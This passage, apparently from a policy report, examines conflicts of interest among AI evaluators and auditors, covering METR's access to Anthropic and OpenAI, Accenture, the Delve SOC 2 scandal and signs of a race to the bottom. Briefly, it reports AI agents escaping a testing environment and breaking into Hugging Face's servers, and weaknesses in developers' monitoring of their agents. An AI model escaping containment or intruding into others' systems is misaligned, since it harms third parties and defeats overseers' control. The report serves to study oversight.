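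Groves and colleagues recommend that, where regulation is weak, the industry explain how assurance helps clients win customers and revenue. The advice is realistic, but a client that buys an audit to increase sales wants a certificate that its customers will accept. It will pay more for a strict audit only if those customers can tell it from a lax one.

Fifteen interviews can't show whether audit fees are falling or whether cheaper audits are worse. There seem to be no good public figures on either, so nobody can yet say whether AI auditors are undercutting each other as some English building control firms do.

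### Evaluators that take no fees

Several leading evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. According to its website, METR has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of the leading companies make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

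Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, also relies mainly on donors. The largest gift listed on its *Funders* page is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But donations haven't kept Epoch entirely free of conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of hard math problems, and Epoch later admitted it should have been more open about the funding.

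METR is an example of an evaluator that needs developers' cooperation but not their money. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The report acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the study. METR let companies withdraw silently, objected to relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

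METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But this is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to please developers even when they don't pay it. Avoiding comparisons also weakens competition on safety, because customers can't favor the more careful developer if they don't know which one it is.

#### METR's criticism of Anthropic

So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost its access by criticizing Anthropic. In March 2026, METR reported several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

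Anthropic then gave METR more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

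The results, published in November, included more criticism. According to Anthropic's public August report, AI was speeding up the company's work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a higher figure, above 2, considered plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

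Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

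METR wasn't obviously lenient here, since it published its criticism and disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence. But the redactions prevent outsiders from doing a back-check to find out whether another evaluator would have drawn a harsher conclusion from the same evidence.

The terms have varied a great deal, even within one year.

| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's control over publication | Result |
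|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Could withdraw silently or redact its own information, but could not block the joint report | METR published its conclusions and described the pressures |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, August to October | Could redact any non-public information | Main conclusions published, most of the key evidence removed |
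| Employee-like access, announced in October | No veto, redactions only in set categories | Too early to judge |

The second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who expected later work to have different terms. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that, in the newest arrangement, six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

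These terms are much better than a veto, but Anthropic decides whether to offer them. The company had also publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, so dropping a critic would have been embarrassing. A developer that expects to react badly to criticism may never let an evaluator in, and its behavior wouldn't appear in a record like this one.

#### Other evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the developer they assess. Barring equity doesn't remove every conflict of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If Accenture earns far more from helping clients use Claude than from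 evaluating it, a harsh evaluation could threaten the larger business. Accountants who sell consulting to the companies they audit have the same problem.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need a developer's staff to speak to them freely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

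The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

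Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A developer has to be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, even to an evaluator. But the case could affect audits whichever account is right, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say as little as possible. No contract between the evaluator and the developer can fully prevent that.

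The dispute didn't stop METR from publishing more criticism of OpenAI. Less than two weeks after the dismissals, METR reported weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system. The dispute may still affect what staff tell METR next time.

#### Access may matter more than fees

The nonprofits seem to worry more about access than fees. METR can raise money from donors, but it depends on AI developers for access to unreleased models. Its own account of the 2026 pilot is the best evidence of this, though its experience with Anthropic shows that evaluators can sometimes resist the pressure this dependence creates.

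Paying such evaluators from a common pool would therefore change little, but a legal right of access, as in Illinois, could help a lot. Commercial auditors, by contrast, can lose both access and income. Many also lack the public reputation that makes a developer look bad if it drops METR after a critical report.

### The security certificates of Delve's clients

Security attestation is the closest commercial market to AI certification. Before a company trusts a software supplier with its data, it often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. The supplier chooses and pays that firm. Many young companies also buy software that collects evidence for the audit and helps them find an auditor.

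Delve sold such software. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked for a former client accused it of selling fake compliance. The writer alleged that hundreds of leaked reports were nearly identical, that Delve had made up evidence such as records of meetings that never happened, and that cooperative audit firms had signed the results with little checking.

Delve denied this, saying that it only provided software and that independent, licensed auditors issued the reports. It said that clients could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network, and that what the writer called fake evidence was templates like those its competitors offered. In April, the startup investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve. Delve's chief executive conceded that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards, but continued to dispute the accusations. He apologized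 to customers, and the company offered them new audits for free.

Neither the split nor the apology proves that the auditors were lenient. Similar wording is also weak evidence by itself, because auditors routinely use templates and many small software companies have similar controls. The best test would be to take a random sample of the reports and check whether the controls they describe existed.

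If the allegations are right, an auditor can depend on a company that sends it clients, which is easy to miss when losing any one client would hardly matter. If a single software company sends an auditor 500 clients that each pay $3,000 a year, the auditor risks losing $1.5 million a year if it displeases that company. A rule that limits how much income an auditor gets from one client wouldn't catch this.

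Delve matters for AI because the same profession now sells AI certification. For example, the joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC builds on the same kind of examination. Accounting firms that do this work must already have a license and be reviewed by another accounting firm, normally every three years. But the firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the review has the same conflict of interest it is supposed to control.

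Some of Delve's clients were AI companies. One of them, LiteLLM, which makes widely used software for connecting to AI models, discovered malware in its product in March 2026. A security certificate can't rule out such an attack, so the malware doesn't show that the audit was bad. But LiteLLM soon dropped Delve and said it would get new certificates through a competitor, with an independent auditor. Clients can therefore move toward stricter auditors once a scandal becomes public. An anonymous writer with leaked documents started this scandal, though, and no one can count on that happening often.

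### Signs of a race to the bottom

Regulators could look for a race to the bottom in AI audits without waiting for a disaster. Most of the evidence they would need is ordinary business information that auditors and developers don't usually publish.

| What to track | What would suggest a race | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of auditor | Developers leave more often after adverse findings and move to more lenient auditors | The old auditor was slow or lacked expertise |
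| Fees and hours | Both fall while the systems become more complex | Auditors have automated their tests |
| Pass rates | They rise fastest where the most auditors compete | Developers have become safer |
| Back-checks | Auditors miss more faults over time, especially those that are gaining clients | Faults have become harder to find |
| Access | Evaluators get less time or more redactions after a critical report | The developer has new security concerns |

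Switching auditors is the most direct sign of client pressure, but there are too few leading AI developers to measure it well. Suppose developers change auditors after 10% of clean reports and 50% of adverse ones. Researchers would need about 20 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. With six developers audited once a year and a third of the reports adverse, collecting 20 adverse reports would take ten years. A regulator would do better to ask these developers for an explanation whenever they change auditors. Statistical tests would work much better for hiring tools and security certificates, which have many more clients.

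Falling audit hours will be hard to interpret, because AI can now do much of the testing. A better measure might be what share of the developer's claims the auditor tested itself rather than took on trust. The assurance levels could help, since they specify what an auditor should see and do.

Pass rates may also fail to distinguish strict auditors from lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to be able to fix faults before the auditor publishes its results. This is good for safety, but a strict auditor who finds 30 faults and gets them all fixed may then publish the same clean report as a lenient one who finds none. Auditors should therefore record the faults they first found as well as those that remained at the end.

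Back-checks would give the best evidence. In AI, the second auditor would need the same version of the model, the first auditor's records and the unredacted evidence. It would help if Illinois began back-checks in 2028, when its first compulsory audits are due, because researchers could later see whether leniency had grown. If it waited until something went wrong, they might find lenient auditors but would have no earlier results to compare them with.
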